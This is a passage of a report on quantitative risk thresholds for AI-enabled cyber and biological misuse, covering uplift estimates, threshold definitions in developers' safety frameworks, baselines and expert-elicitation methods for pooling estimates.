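Different assumptions could overturn it, however. The 60% success rate comes from a simulation with a fixed way into the network. Anterola and colleagues also estimated the rate by multiplying the chances of success at each stage of an attack, which gave 8.4%, about a seventh as high. They could not explain the gap. The added harm falls to roughly $0.55 billion if we use 8.4% for the attacks on large companies, take the lowest baseline and assume complete defence against common attacks. All three assumptions would have to hold at once, but none is absurd.

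Other assumptions make the total too low. The calculation counts only the extra attempts that AI causes and assumes that AI doesn't help criminals who would have attacked anyway. If existing ransomware attacks on large companies also succeeded 60% of the time instead of the assumed 50%, that alone would add $20 billion. AI agents working without supervision could also increase the number of attacks by far more than the assumed 2% to 20%. The calculation also assumes that Mythos Preview gives almost no help against well-protected organisations, which would be hard to assume of Astra, the model that OpenAI placed at its Critical level.

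The 1.5% target is much less certain than the conclusion about public access. With the other inputs unchanged, it would be about 7% at the lowest baseline and 0.7% at the highest. The figure for vetted customers is also uncertain. It is $0.32 billion at the central baseline, but would pass $1 billion if a little over three times as much misuse got through as the authors assumed. Nobody has published the measurements that would settle this, such as how often criminals pass identity checks or get around monitoring.

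The calculation also can't determine where the capability threshold should be. With the same assumptions about common attacks, a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add about $49.9 billion a year in harm, far over the $1 billion limit. Anterola and colleagues therefore justify their proposed trigger by pointing to the first complete runs of the simulation, and say it would stand even if the harm figures changed.

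The $1 billion limit is itself part of the problem. SB 53 applies it to a single incident, while the calculation adds up a year of mostly small crimes. The limit is also only 0.2% of the estimated baseline, so nobody could detect a rise of that size in the world's cybercrime losses. A more useful limit would count only large incidents, or allow more harm in total. Either change would require a judgement about what society should tolerate, even with better data.

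### Why there is no number for biological harm

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues could describe the scenarios and split an attack into stages, but they had no reliable values to put into the formula.

In cybercrime, researchers can observe attempts, successes and losses, and correct estimates that turn out wrong. Sophisticated biological attacks have almost never been attempted in the modern era, so nobody has observed how often a complete attack succeeds, and casualty figures are hypothetical. Specialists can still estimate how a given group would do at each stage and state how unsure they are, but they have almost no past attacks to check those estimates against.

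Most existing tests cover the stages that depend on information, so they don't fill the gap. Models already do very well on questions about planning, and some of those tests are saturated. The later stages depend more on materials, equipment and practical skill, and few accepted tests cover them. Trials in which specialists work with a model come closer to covering the whole process, but Anterola and colleagues found only one company, Anthropic, running them, and outsiders cannot repeat them.

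Good results on the easy stages are weak evidence that a model raises the overall chance of success, because that chance is the product of the chances at each stage. In a hypothetical case where planning succeeds 80% of the time and everything after it succeeds 1% of the time, the overall chance is 0.8%. A model that made planning perfect would raise it only to 1%. A model that raised the later stages from 1% to 5% would raise it to 4%, but a test of planning would miss this. Anterola and colleagues therefore say that a future threshold should be triggered only by evidence of uplift at the stages that now hold attackers back.

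This reasoning can also make the risk look lower than it is. Some of the practical stages can be completed in more than one way, so giving each a single probability may underestimate the chance of success. The barriers are also weakening as AI tools take over more design work and laboratories automate more of their procedures. A developer that relies on the need for practical skill to keep the risk low needs to keep checking that it still does.

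Companies' thresholds for help to beginners already use similar wording, so better wording alone would not produce a number. Anterola and colleagues conclude that the field first needs stage-by-stage estimates from a varied group of specialists, and a test of the whole process that models have not yet saturated. Until then, a developer can use the stages to decide what to test, but a figure for expected deaths would be little more than a guess.

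### When stages depend on each other

Multiplying the success rates for each stage can give the wrong answer if each rate isn't conditional on success at the earlier stages. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at any stage 80% of the time, while the other half succeed 20% of the time. The average at each stage is 50%, so multiplying the averages for a three-stage attack gives 12.5%. But skilled attackers complete all three stages 51.2% of the time and unskilled ones 0.8% of the time, so the true average is 26%, more than twice as high.

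Multiplying the specialists' estimates would give the right answer if they were conditional probabilities. Attackers who complete the first stage are mostly skilled, so their chance of completing the second is 68%, and those who complete the second have about a 76% chance at the third. For alternative routes, assuming independence overstates the chance of success instead. If two routes each have an average success rate of 50%, the chance of getting through by at least one is 66%, rather than the 75% that independence would imply, because attackers who fail at one route tend to fail at the other.

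A Bayesian network deals with this by representing the shared cause. It is a diagram in which each variable is a node and arrows show which variables affect which. "Attacker skill" would be one node with an arrow to each stage. The network can also update its estimates when new evidence arrives. After an attacker completes the first stage, the probability that they are skilled rises from 50% to 80%, and the estimated probability of completing each remaining stage rises too.

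In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose building cyber thresholds on such networks. They would break a threshold's wording into variables, such as the quality of the malicious code a model produces, and estimate them from benchmarks, expert judgement and reports of real attacks. The network would then give the probability that the risk is low, medium, high or intolerable. A developer could use it to find which ability, if it improved unexpectedly, would bring the model closest to the threshold, or which defence would reduce the risk most. Because defences can also be nodes, the developer would not have to follow Anterola and colleagues in setting them to zero.

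This approach differs from the six-step method partly in degree. Murray and colleagues also use a Bayesian network to combine their estimates, and their probabilities for each stage assume success at the earlier ones. But they keep the network simple. For example, they don't link the number of attackers to the chance of success, although more people would probably try an attack that had become easier. Their method describes particular attacks in detail, whereas Jackson and colleagues want to capture more generally how attackers, defences and AI abilities affect one another.

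That broader picture needs many more probability estimates. If a node depends on five variables with two states each, someone has to estimate its probability for 32 combinations. With ten variables, there are 1,024. Standard networks also can't contain loops, so they are bad at representing attackers who change their methods after defenders respond. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which has several of the same authors, concludes that most current models assume independence and that this is rarely justified. A larger network removes that assumption but may need hundreds of guessed probabilities instead.

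For a first threshold, fixing the type of attacker and asking for conditional probabilities is probably enough, since this accounts for much of the dependence with little extra work. A network is more useful when one variable affects many stages, or when the verdict depends heavily on defences. Jackson and colleagues expect early networks to be small or medium-sized and to cover only a few of the most important thresholds.

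Jackson and colleagues also criticise existing thresholds for using yes-or-no cut-offs instead of probabilities. But a developer still has to decide whether to release a model, so it needs a cut-off, even if that is a 5% probability of intolerable risk instead of a test score. They accept that a network can't determine what the cut-off should be.

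## The parts of a precise threshold definition

Once a developer has chosen the tasks to test, it has to write the threshold so that someone outside the company could apply it and reach the same verdict. The definition needs nine parts. Five describe the ability: the actor, the task, the baseline, the size of the uplift and the required reliability. The other four are the test conditions, the rule for deciding under uncertainty, who decides, and what happens as a result.

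### Describing the ability

The actor is whoever the model would help. The definition should cover the actor's training, money and team size, because each affects the result. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a novice as anyone with "a basic relevant technical background". The word "relevant" probably excludes a programmer who knows no biology, but Anthropic's wording includes such a person. If a threshold concerns a model acting alone, the developer should state that no human actor is involved.

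The definition needs to say what counts as finishing the task. "Create a biological threat" could mean producing a convincing plan, making a small amount of an agent, or having enough of it in a usable form. With a model's help, many people might produce a plan, but very few might produce a weapon. An observer should be able to tell whether a participant has finished without asking an expert. If the real task is too dangerous to run, the developer has to specify a substitute and explain why success at it would indicate success at the real task.

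A baseline needs a list of tools and a date. The size of the uplift needs a number and a unit, such as a ratio or a difference in percentage points. Ratios don't work when nobody succeeds without the model. If no novice finishes without the model and one in 200 finishes with it, the ratio is infinite, although the difference is only half a percentage point.

Required reliability is how often an attempt has to succeed. Suppose a model working alone breaks into a network once in ten tries. If the tries are cheap and independent, an attacker who makes 22 of them has about a 90% chance of getting in at least once:

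*1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90*

A developer should usually set the required success rate low for cyberattacks, because attackers can often retry until one works. In a biological attack, each attempt may take months and use up scarce materials, so the attacker may never get a second one. A one-in-ten chance of success would still be alarming because of the scale of the harm, but the attacker couldn't make success nearly certain by trying repeatedly.

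### Describing the procedure

The same model can pass or fail the same test depending on the tools it has, how much computation it can use and whether its safeguards are on. OpenAI aims to test each model at its strongest settings, in a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests, and with the best available scaffolds (software that gives a model tools and lets it work in many steps). If the company plans to publish the weights, it may also train the model further before testing, because users could do the same. It treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since someone may later find a better way to draw them out. However, OpenAI's framework doesn't include a computation budget, so an evaluator who spends $10 on each attempt and one who spends $10,000 could both follow it and get different results.

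Outsiders also need to be able to repeat the measurement. OpenAI's proposal for common thresholds relies partly on perplexity. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report that draws on TechCrunch, says OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published values also come from its internal code, which outsiders can't check. A shared threshold would at least have to specify the text on which every developer measures perplexity.

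A precise threshold definition includes a rule for what to do when the results are unclear. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It did not conclude that Astra met the threshold until 1 September. A developer that waits for proof would have treated Astra as below Critical for those three and a half weeks. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet legal requirements, OpenAI says it has treated models as past a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, but it doesn't promise to do so every time. A full rule would also state how much statistical confidence is needed to rule out that a model has crossed the threshold.

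Ideally, the person who judges the result should not be the person who wants the launch. At OpenAI, a group of internal leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) adds a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before it moves on to customers. Its wording on oversight is looser, since determinations "may be reviewed" with the group.

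Finally, the definition has to specify what action follows from the verdict. For a model at Critical, OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Astra reached Critical in September 2026, while the company was still rewriting the framework, and OpenAI set out the safeguards in its announcement of the result. Readers now need both the framework and the announcement to know what follows from a Critical verdict.

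### How four developers fill the parts

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the plan on 18 August, but OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version by early December. It was still using its two levels in November, when it rated another model, GPT-6 Cyber, as Critical, so the April 2025 wording is the one to compare. For Anthropic, the table uses version 3.4 of its policy, from July 2026, which has no cyber threshold. The table covers one domain each for Google DeepMind and Meta. Google DeepMind's cyber wording comes from version 3.0 of its framework, as quoted by Anterola and colleagues. It probably did not change in version 3.1, released in April 2026, because the two main changes listed in Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* are earlier tracking of some risks and stronger security. Meta's row describes its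 2025 framework.

| Threshold | Actor | Task | Baseline | Size of uplift | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology, High | Novice with a basic relevant background | Create a known biological or chemical threat; no finishing point | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | "Meaningful"; no number | Blank |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Basic technical background, such as a science degree | Make or obtain a weapon and use it | Blank | "Significantly help"; no number | Blank |
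| Anthropic, CB-2 | Team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Design a new weapon and carry it through to use, with harm at least comparable to COVID-19 | For example, the best AI models of 2023 | Team no longer needs one of perhaps a few hundred specialists | Blank |
| Meta, biology | People with low or moderate skill | Spread of known weapons of medium impact | Existing tools, including competitors' models; no fixed date | Outcome must be newly possible | Blank |
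| OpenAI, cyber, High | Blank | Automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws | "Existing bottlenecks"; no date | Bottlenecks removed | Blank |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | None; the model works alone | Exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or devise and carry out new kinds of attack | Blank | None needed; the ability itself counts | "Many" systems; no success rate |
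| Google DeepMind, cyber | Blank | "High impact cyber attacks" | Without generative AI; no date | "Sufficient" for added harm "at severe scale" | Blank |

None of these thresholds includes a required success rate or a number for the uplift. CB-2 comes closest to a complete definition, because a reader can picture the team, the job and the specialist whom the model would replace. But it is unclear whether a model that could replace the specialist in one project out of five would meet the threshold.

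The missing baselines in OpenAI's cyber thresholds matter less than they seem to, because these thresholds concern what a model can do by itself and testing that doesn't require a control group. But the meaning of "hardened" changes as defences improve. A company network that was hard to break into in 2025 may be an easy target by 2028, so whether a model crosses the threshold could depend on which year's network the testers build.

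The evidence that OpenAI released for GPT-6 Cyber shows how undefined words make a threshold verdict hard to check. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla classed as high severity. The model also helped to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and 588 of those flaws were previously unknown. These results cover two pieces of software and researchers took part in the work, whereas the Critical threshold refers to many systems and no human intervention. OpenAI may well have had further evidence, but outsiders can't judge from these figures whether the model meets the threshold unless they know how many systems count as "many" and how much human help is allowed.

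OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* fills some of the gaps. Its middle cyber tier repeats much of the High threshold's wording and adds an actor, "small organizations". The framework also gives examples of each tier, but the biology examples overlap. An example of the lowest tier is a model that troubleshoots common failures without prompting, and many such models would also fit an example from the tier above, a model that enables "accurate and successful troubleshooting".

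The two documents also set very different scales for harm. In the Preparedness Framework, severe harm means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The legal document covers single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. The dollar figures differ by a factor of over a hundred, so readers can't tell how much harm "severe" means when a threshold gives no number, as in Google DeepMind's cyber threshold.

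Developers tend to set out the four procedural parts once, for all of their thresholds:

| Developer | Test conditions | Rule under uncertainty | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Strongest settings, few refusals; no computation budget | Has treated models as over the line when it could not rule this out | Leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | High: safeguards before release. Critical: halt until standards exist |
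| Google DeepMind | "Appropriate" tools and computation; no budget | Alert thresholds give early warning; no figures | Internal governance bodies | Safeguards before outside release, with a safety case at critical levels |
| Anthropic | No specific tests named in advance | Asks for a strong argument that risk is low | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | CB-1: current protections. CB-2: the same protections over more uses |

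A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Meta's framework also covers some of the parts of a precise threshold definition. METR found that it addresses capability elicitation, accountability and the conditions for halting development.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses alert thresholds to warn the company that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response. If the company judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from that level, the response may include changing the alert threshold. That makes sense when the threshold was set too low, but it also lets the company move a threshold after a model has passed it. Version 3.1 doesn't include figures for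 the alert thresholds, so a reader would have trouble noticing such a change.

The "what follows" entry for Anthropic also obscures the difference between the measures the company plans to take and those it recommends for the whole industry. Its policy lists both beside each threshold. For CB-2, the industry recommendation is protection that would probably hold against well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's own plan is to extend its existing protections to more uses, find the most worrying routes to a weapon and share policy recommendations with governments. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry measures unilaterally, so a reader who sees only those would overestimate what the company plans to do when a model crosses CB-2.

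### SaferAI's scores

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The study was done for SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, and gives a reason for each of the 780 scores.

Their standard for a threshold starts with a risk tolerance, which is another name for a risk threshold. The company should then choose a measurable indicator of risk and another of how well its safeguards work, and set a mark on each. If a model reaches the risk mark, the safeguards must reach theirs. The company should use a risk model to show why this pair of marks keeps the risk within the tolerance, and the marks should include a safety margin. The company should also commit to pausing if the safeguards can't reach their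 mark.

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, often because its thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best competitor's practice on each criterion. It would get 54% overall and 75% on governance, but only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, which covers risk tolerance and thresholds. The median score on that part was 17%. So a company could find good examples to follow on who should decide, but few on where to set a threshold and how to justify it.

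Stelling and colleagues' scores measure whether a commitment is present, not how good it is or whether the company keeps it. The criteria follow an earlier proposal by Campos, who also co-wrote the assessment, so they favour one view of risk management. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published new versions of their frameworks since the assessment. A low score doesn't show that a company's thresholds are in the wrong place, but it does suggest, as do the blanks in the comparison above, that outsiders can't tell where they are.

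The law may discourage companies from filling in those blanks. Under California's SB 53, a developer can face a fine of up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues point out that it isn't yet clear what counts as a violation. A company can nearly always argue that it kept a promise to act when help becomes "significant", whereas a court could check whether it kept a promise to act at a rise of ten percentage points.

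### Fixed and moving baselines

OpenAI's biology threshold and Anthropic's CB-2 both use fixed baselines. OpenAI's is the tools available in 2021, before modern chatbots, and Anthropic's is the best models of 2023, which included GPT-4. The same new model therefore gives more uplift over OpenAI's baseline than over Anthropic's. A baseline can also move as tools improve. Meta's includes whatever competitors have already released, and other developers could compare each new model with their own previous one.

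A moving baseline allows the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum warns about. Suppose 10% of novices can finish a task, and a developer promises to act if a new model raises the success rate by more than 20% relative to the model before it. It then releases five models, each of which raises the rate by 15%. The rate goes from 10% to 11.5%, then to 13.2%, 15.2%, 17.5% and finally 20.1%:

*1.15 × 1.15 × 1.15 × 1.15 × 1.15 ≈ 2.01*

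Twice as many novices now succeed, but no model has crossed the threshold. If the baseline had stayed at the original 10%, the second model would have crossed the threshold, because 13.2% is 32% higher than 10%. A moving baseline also favours developers that release often, since a developer that made the same progress in a single release would easily have crossed the threshold.

Fixed baselines are hard to recreate later, and the thresholds based on them can stop being useful. To measure what novices could do with the tools of 2021, researchers have to recruit people today, keep them away from chatbots and turn off the AI answers in their search engines. Some of the recruits will have learned their subject with a chatbot's help, which researchers can't undo. Researchers could reuse an old control group instead, but then they couldn't separate the model's effect from differences between the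 old and new recruits. After a few years, every leading model may also be past the threshold, so testing the next one against it would give a developer no new information. The developer can solve this by adding a higher threshold, as long as it keeps the old one.

The best argument for a moving baseline is that withholding a model prevents little harm if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. This is a good reason to consider competitors' models when deciding whether to release a model, but not when measuring what it can do. Google DeepMind partly separates the two. Its cyber threshold compares the model with a world without generative AI, but the company can consider similar public models with few safeguards when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

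However, that can bring the creep back when a developer decides whether to release a model, and Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry. A developer could guard against this by publishing both the rise over the fixed baseline and the rise over what is already public for each model, and by setting a limit on the first figure that stays the same whatever competitors release.

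### Rewriting a vague threshold

Google DeepMind's cyber threshold covers a model that gives "sufficient uplift" for added harm at severe scale, which leaves more to interpretation than most thresholds do. One way to make it testable is to pick a single scenario, such as an extortion attack on a medium-sized company, and fill in all nine parts of the definition. All the numbers below are invented.

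| Part | Testable version |
|---|---|
| Actor | Adults with one year of general IT training who have never worked in security |
| Task | Starting from an ordinary employee's login, take control of the file server and its backups in a simulated network of 50 machines, within five working days |
| Baseline | Similar people attacking the same network without generative AI; security tools, published flaws and the network's software all date from 1 January 2026 |
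| Size of uplift | The share who finish is at least 20 percentage points higher with the model |
| Reliability | Each person gets one attempt. The model also crosses the threshold if it finishes at least one run in ten alone |
| Test conditions | Safeguards off, best available tools, up to $1,000 of computation per person or run |
| Rule under uncertainty | The model counts as over the threshold unless the results rule that out |
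| Who decides | An outside evaluator, named before testing starts |
| What follows | Access for vetted customers only, until an outside team spends 200 hours trying to get help with the task past the safeguards and fails |

With the actor defined this way, two laboratories could recruit participants separately and end up with similar groups. The description leaves out experienced criminals, who may gain more from the model than beginners do, so the developer would need another threshold for them.

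Computer logs can show whether a participant has finished the task, so nobody has to judge what "high impact" means. But the test starts with a working login, so it doesn't measure whether a participant could break in. The simulated company also has no staff who might notice the attack and respond, and gaining control of the backups doesn't show that an attacker would get paid.

Fixing the same date for the tools and the network keeps the comparison fair. If the control group had tools from 2021 and the network ran software from 2026, some people would fail only because their tools were out of date, and the comparison would overstate the model's effect. But by 2028 the network may no longer resemble a real company's, and a new model may have seen descriptions of it during training. The developer would then have to build another network and run the control group again, and it should report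 results on both networks to show whether the threshold has changed.

The 20 points come from a limit on risk. Suppose people like these make 1,000 extortion attempts a year, each success costs the victim $500,000, and the developer will accept at most $100 million of added harm. If the number of attempts stays the same, a rise of 20 percentage points uses up the whole limit:

*1,000 × 0.20 × $500,000 = $100 million*

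This gives critics something specific to challenge, such as the number of attempts or the cost of each success. But the test doesn't measure the number of attacks, which the original wording covered because it is part of expected harm. Suppose 5% of attempts succeed without the model, which makes 50 successes a year. If the model also doubles the number of attempts to 2,000, a success rate of only 12.5% produces 250 successes, which is the limit. The threshold should then be a rise of 7.5 percentage points, and a model that raised success by 15 points would pass the test while causing far more harm than the developer meant to accept.

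Counting runs in which the model works alone partly makes up for this, because a model that needs no human help can attack many companies at once. An attacker can rerun a model until it succeeds, which is a reason to set the bar as low as one run in ten, though I expect objections that a single lucky run could trigger the threshold.

With the safeguards off, the test measures what the model can do, but it overstates what an ordinary customer could get the model to do. The $1,000 budget lets two evaluators compare their results, but it is far less than a government would spend, and it will buy more computation each year as prices fall.

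Counting unclear results as a crossing puts the burden of proof on the developer. A trial with very few people will rarely rule anything out, so the developer has a reason to pay for a larger one. Some harmless models will also be restricted. An outside evaluator has no stake in the launch, but needs access to an unreleased model without safeguards, which creates a security risk and takes time to arrange.

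The release condition is easy to check because the outside team either gets the help or doesn't. But thousands of real users would put in far more than two hundred hours, so passing should be only a minimum requirement. A fixed test may also suit future kinds of safeguards poorly.

The largest loss in the rewritten threshold is breadth, because it covers a single scenario instead of every kind of serious cyberattack. A model could be very good at attacking power stations without reaching it. Google DeepMind could keep the original, broad wording and attach several tests like this one. A model would then count as reaching the threshold if even one of them could not be ruled out, and experts could still find that a model had reached it in a way that no test covered.

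## Asking domain experts for numbers

Anterola and colleagues chose most of the inputs to their cyber calculation themselves. They say a mature version would replace these inputs with incident records, test results and estimates from a structured panel of specialists. The panel method is called expert elicitation, and American nuclear regulators use it to estimate the risks of power plants, where there have been too few serious accidents to estimate the risks from past cases alone.

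### What to ask and what to measure

A developer needs experts to estimate quantities that no test can measure, such as how many people would attempt an attack. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates that about three in every 100 million people with a science degree would try to make a virus each year, and that the figure would double if AI could coach them through the laboratory work and the planning. Both numbers depend on people's motives, which a laboratory trial can't reveal.

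Experts also have to judge which stage of an attack stops most attackers, so that the developer knows what to test. They have to estimate from a test score how likely a real attacker is to succeed, given alarms, missing equipment and unreliable partners. And they have to estimate how much harm a successful attack would cause.

If a test can answer the question, the developer should run the test. Before a trial of whether chatbots help beginners with laboratory work, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was that 12% of beginners would finish the three main tasks with only the internet, and 27% with chatbots as well. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. A developer relying on the forecasts would have concluded that mid-2025 models gave beginners a large uplift, which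 the trial did not find.

### Choosing the panel

One estimate can require expertise from several fields. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked cybersecurity specialists how likely a criminal gang was to build and deploy working malware with an AI model's help. The specialists wanted to know how well defended the target was, how good the gang was at using AI models and how much time it had. A network defender is probably the best judge of the target, a police analyst of the gang, and an AI evaluator of the model's capabilities.

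Estimates about biological weapons draw on several kinds of expertise. A virologist knows where experiments fail, and a specialist in past weapons programmes knows why groups with money and trained staff still failed to produce or release an agent. A public health specialist can estimate how soon doctors would notice an outbreak. An AI specialist can say whether a high test score reflects real ability and how soon the next model will beat that score. These experts should agree on one scenario before any of them gives a number.

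Knowing a field doesn't guarantee good estimates about it. The 17 virologists in Parry and colleagues' survey were the least accurate, with median forecasts of 30% without chatbots and 40% with them. The 30 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest with 8% and 16%, and the 30 biosecurity experts fell in between. The groups were small, and none of the differences between them was statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that forecasters beat specialists. It is still a good reason to include some forecasters, and to have the virologists explain to them what usually goes wrong.

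### From private estimates to a pooled number

An ordinary meeting is a poor way to get a number from experts, because people tend to follow whoever speaks first or is most senior. In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer separately and anonymously. An organiser sends everyone a summary of the answers and the reasons for them, the experts revise, and the process repeats until the answers settle. But experts may move towards the middle just to end the disagreement.

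IDEA is a modified Delphi procedure whose name stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate. It usually has two rounds of estimates and doesn't aim for consensus.

The organiser should start by training the experts. They practise on questions with known answers, and many discover that the truth falls outside their ranges more often than they expected. They also go through the wording of the real questions. In the malware workshop, some experts were unsure whether "can solve" meant solving a task once or every time, and answered on different assumptions.

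Each expert then privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. Starting with the two ends makes people think about how they could be wrong before they commit to a figure. Because the experts choose their own confidence levels, the organiser has to convert the ranges to a common one. Suppose an expert's best guess is 20%, with a range of 10% to 30% and 50% confidence. To get an 80% range, the organiser stretches each side by 80/50:

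*20 − (10 × 80/50) = 4%, and 20 + (10 × 80/50) = 36%*

Next, the experts see and discuss one another's numbers and reasons, mainly to catch misread questions and share evidence. In the malware workshop, one expert put the gang's chance of success at 75% in the easiest case and cut it to 30% after the discussion. Everyone then gives a second estimate in private, and the organiser combines these mathematically. In their six-step method, Murray and colleagues let the experts estimate in their own time, because it is hard to gather many specialists at once and long sessions tire them.

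### Weighting experts by their accuracy

The simplest way to combine estimates is to count every expert equally. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. Each expert answers the real questions and a set of "seed" questions, often about ten, whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn. For every question, real or seed, the expert gives three values that the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

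Those three values create four bands. If an expert's ranges are accurate, then over many questions 5% of the true answers will fall in the lowest band, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. Cooke's calibration score is the probability that an expert with accurate ranges would miss this pattern by at least as much by chance. If the true answers to ten questions fall 1, 4, 5 and 0 across an expert's bands, the expert scores about 0.68. An overconfident expert whose bands contain 3, 2, 2 and 3 of the true answers scores about 0.002.

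The method multiplies this score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, and gives no weight to anyone whose calibration is below a cut-off. Calibration scores can differ by a factor of several hundred, while narrowness varies much less, so experts gain little from narrow ranges that miss the truth.

The hard part is finding seed questions that resemble the real ones. For example, there is no set of past AI-assisted epidemics whose death tolls experts could estimate. Parry and colleagues did something similar to Cooke's method by scoring their respondents on 12 questions with known outcomes and picking out the most accurate fifth. They also asked everyone for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3% for the whole panel and 0.18% for the most accurate 15 people.

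Selecting the most accurate forecasters did little to settle the disagreement. In the whole panel, the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Among the 15 most accurate forecasters, the middle half still ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%, a factor of more than 70.

### Five estimates and one limit

When experts disagree this much, whether a model exceeds the limit can depend on how the developer combines their answers. In the earlier extortion scenario, the limit was $20 million of added harm a year. Suppose five experts estimate that a new model would add $2 million, $5 million, $10 million, $60 million and $200 million. The arithmetic mean is their sum divided by five. The geometric mean is the fifth root of their product, and the median is the middle value.

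| Pooling rule | All five estimates | Without the $200 million estimate | If the lowest were $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | $55.4 million | $19.3 million | $55.0 million |
| Geometric mean | $16.4 million | $8.8 million | $6.5 million |
| Median | $10 million | $7.5 million | $10 million |

With all five experts included, the model is over the limit by the arithmetic mean but under it by the geometric mean and the median. The arithmetic mean depends heavily on the highest estimate, and without that expert's estimate the model would be just under the limit. The geometric mean is more sensitive to very low estimates, and a single estimate of zero would make it zero. Extreme estimates hardly affect the median, which would stay at $10 million even if the most worried expert said $20 billion.

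If the limit is on expected harm, the arithmetic mean is usually the right choice. If the five experts are equally likely to be right, there is a one-in-five chance of $200 million in harm, which alone adds $40 million to the average. The geometric mean and the median better describe what a typical expert thinks, but they give little weight to a rare disaster that only one expert takes seriously.

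*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* effectively uses the arithmetic mean. Each run of its simulation draws all its values from one randomly chosen expert, so the average of the runs is the average of the experts' individual totals, and the full spread shows how far the experts disagree. A developer should publish its rule for combining estimates before the estimates come in, because choosing the rule afterwards is another way of setting the threshold to fit the result.

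### Two cyber panels

The malware workshop was a pilot for SaferAI. Murray and colleagues invited 20 specialists. Of these, 11 accepted and 7 answered every question. The organisers then excluded two people who had misunderstood what they were estimating.

The workshop lasted two hours and used five hacking puzzles from Cybench, a benchmark that records how long the fastest human team took to solve each puzzle. Those times ranged from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the gang's chance of success with a model that could reliably solve that puzzle but none harder. The baseline of 25% without a model came from forecasters in another study. The experts' estimates were 30% to 35% for the models of the time, and 40% to 65% for a model that could solve the hardest puzzles.

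The organisers had divided the experts into two groups, which disagreed sharply. For the hardest puzzle, the final answers were 70%, 70% and 75% in the first group and 38% and 38% in the second. The average, 58%, doesn't reflect either group's view. If a capability threshold required the gang's chance of success to double to 50%, only the first group would say the model had crossed it.

The more worried group thought that many gangs have limited technical skill, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. The other group thought that puzzles are isolated problems, while real malware has to work in an environment where many things can go wrong. Testing models on more puzzles would not settle this disagreement, but it might be settled by a trial in which people try to build something closer to real malware, with and without a model.

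Discussion also brought the members of each group closer to agreement. On the fourth puzzle, the worried group's answers ranged from 40% to 60% before discussion and from 55% to 60% afterwards, while the other group settled on 33%. Agreement within a panel is therefore weak evidence that the panel is right. Running two separate groups is an easy way to find out how much the answer depends on who is on the panel.

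For the larger study, the SaferAI researchers approached 43 specialists, and nine took part. The panel considered a single scenario, ransomware against a small company. The scenario had ten factors and five levels of model ability, so each expert had to make 50 estimates and revise them after a discussion led by superforecasters.

The nine experts agreed more about the chance of success at each stage than about quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack. Their disagreement about those quantities also grew as the hypothetical model became more capable. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no fixed upper limit. Expected harm is calculated by multiplying these estimates together, so a tenfold disagreement about the number of attackers becomes a tenfold disagreement about the total.

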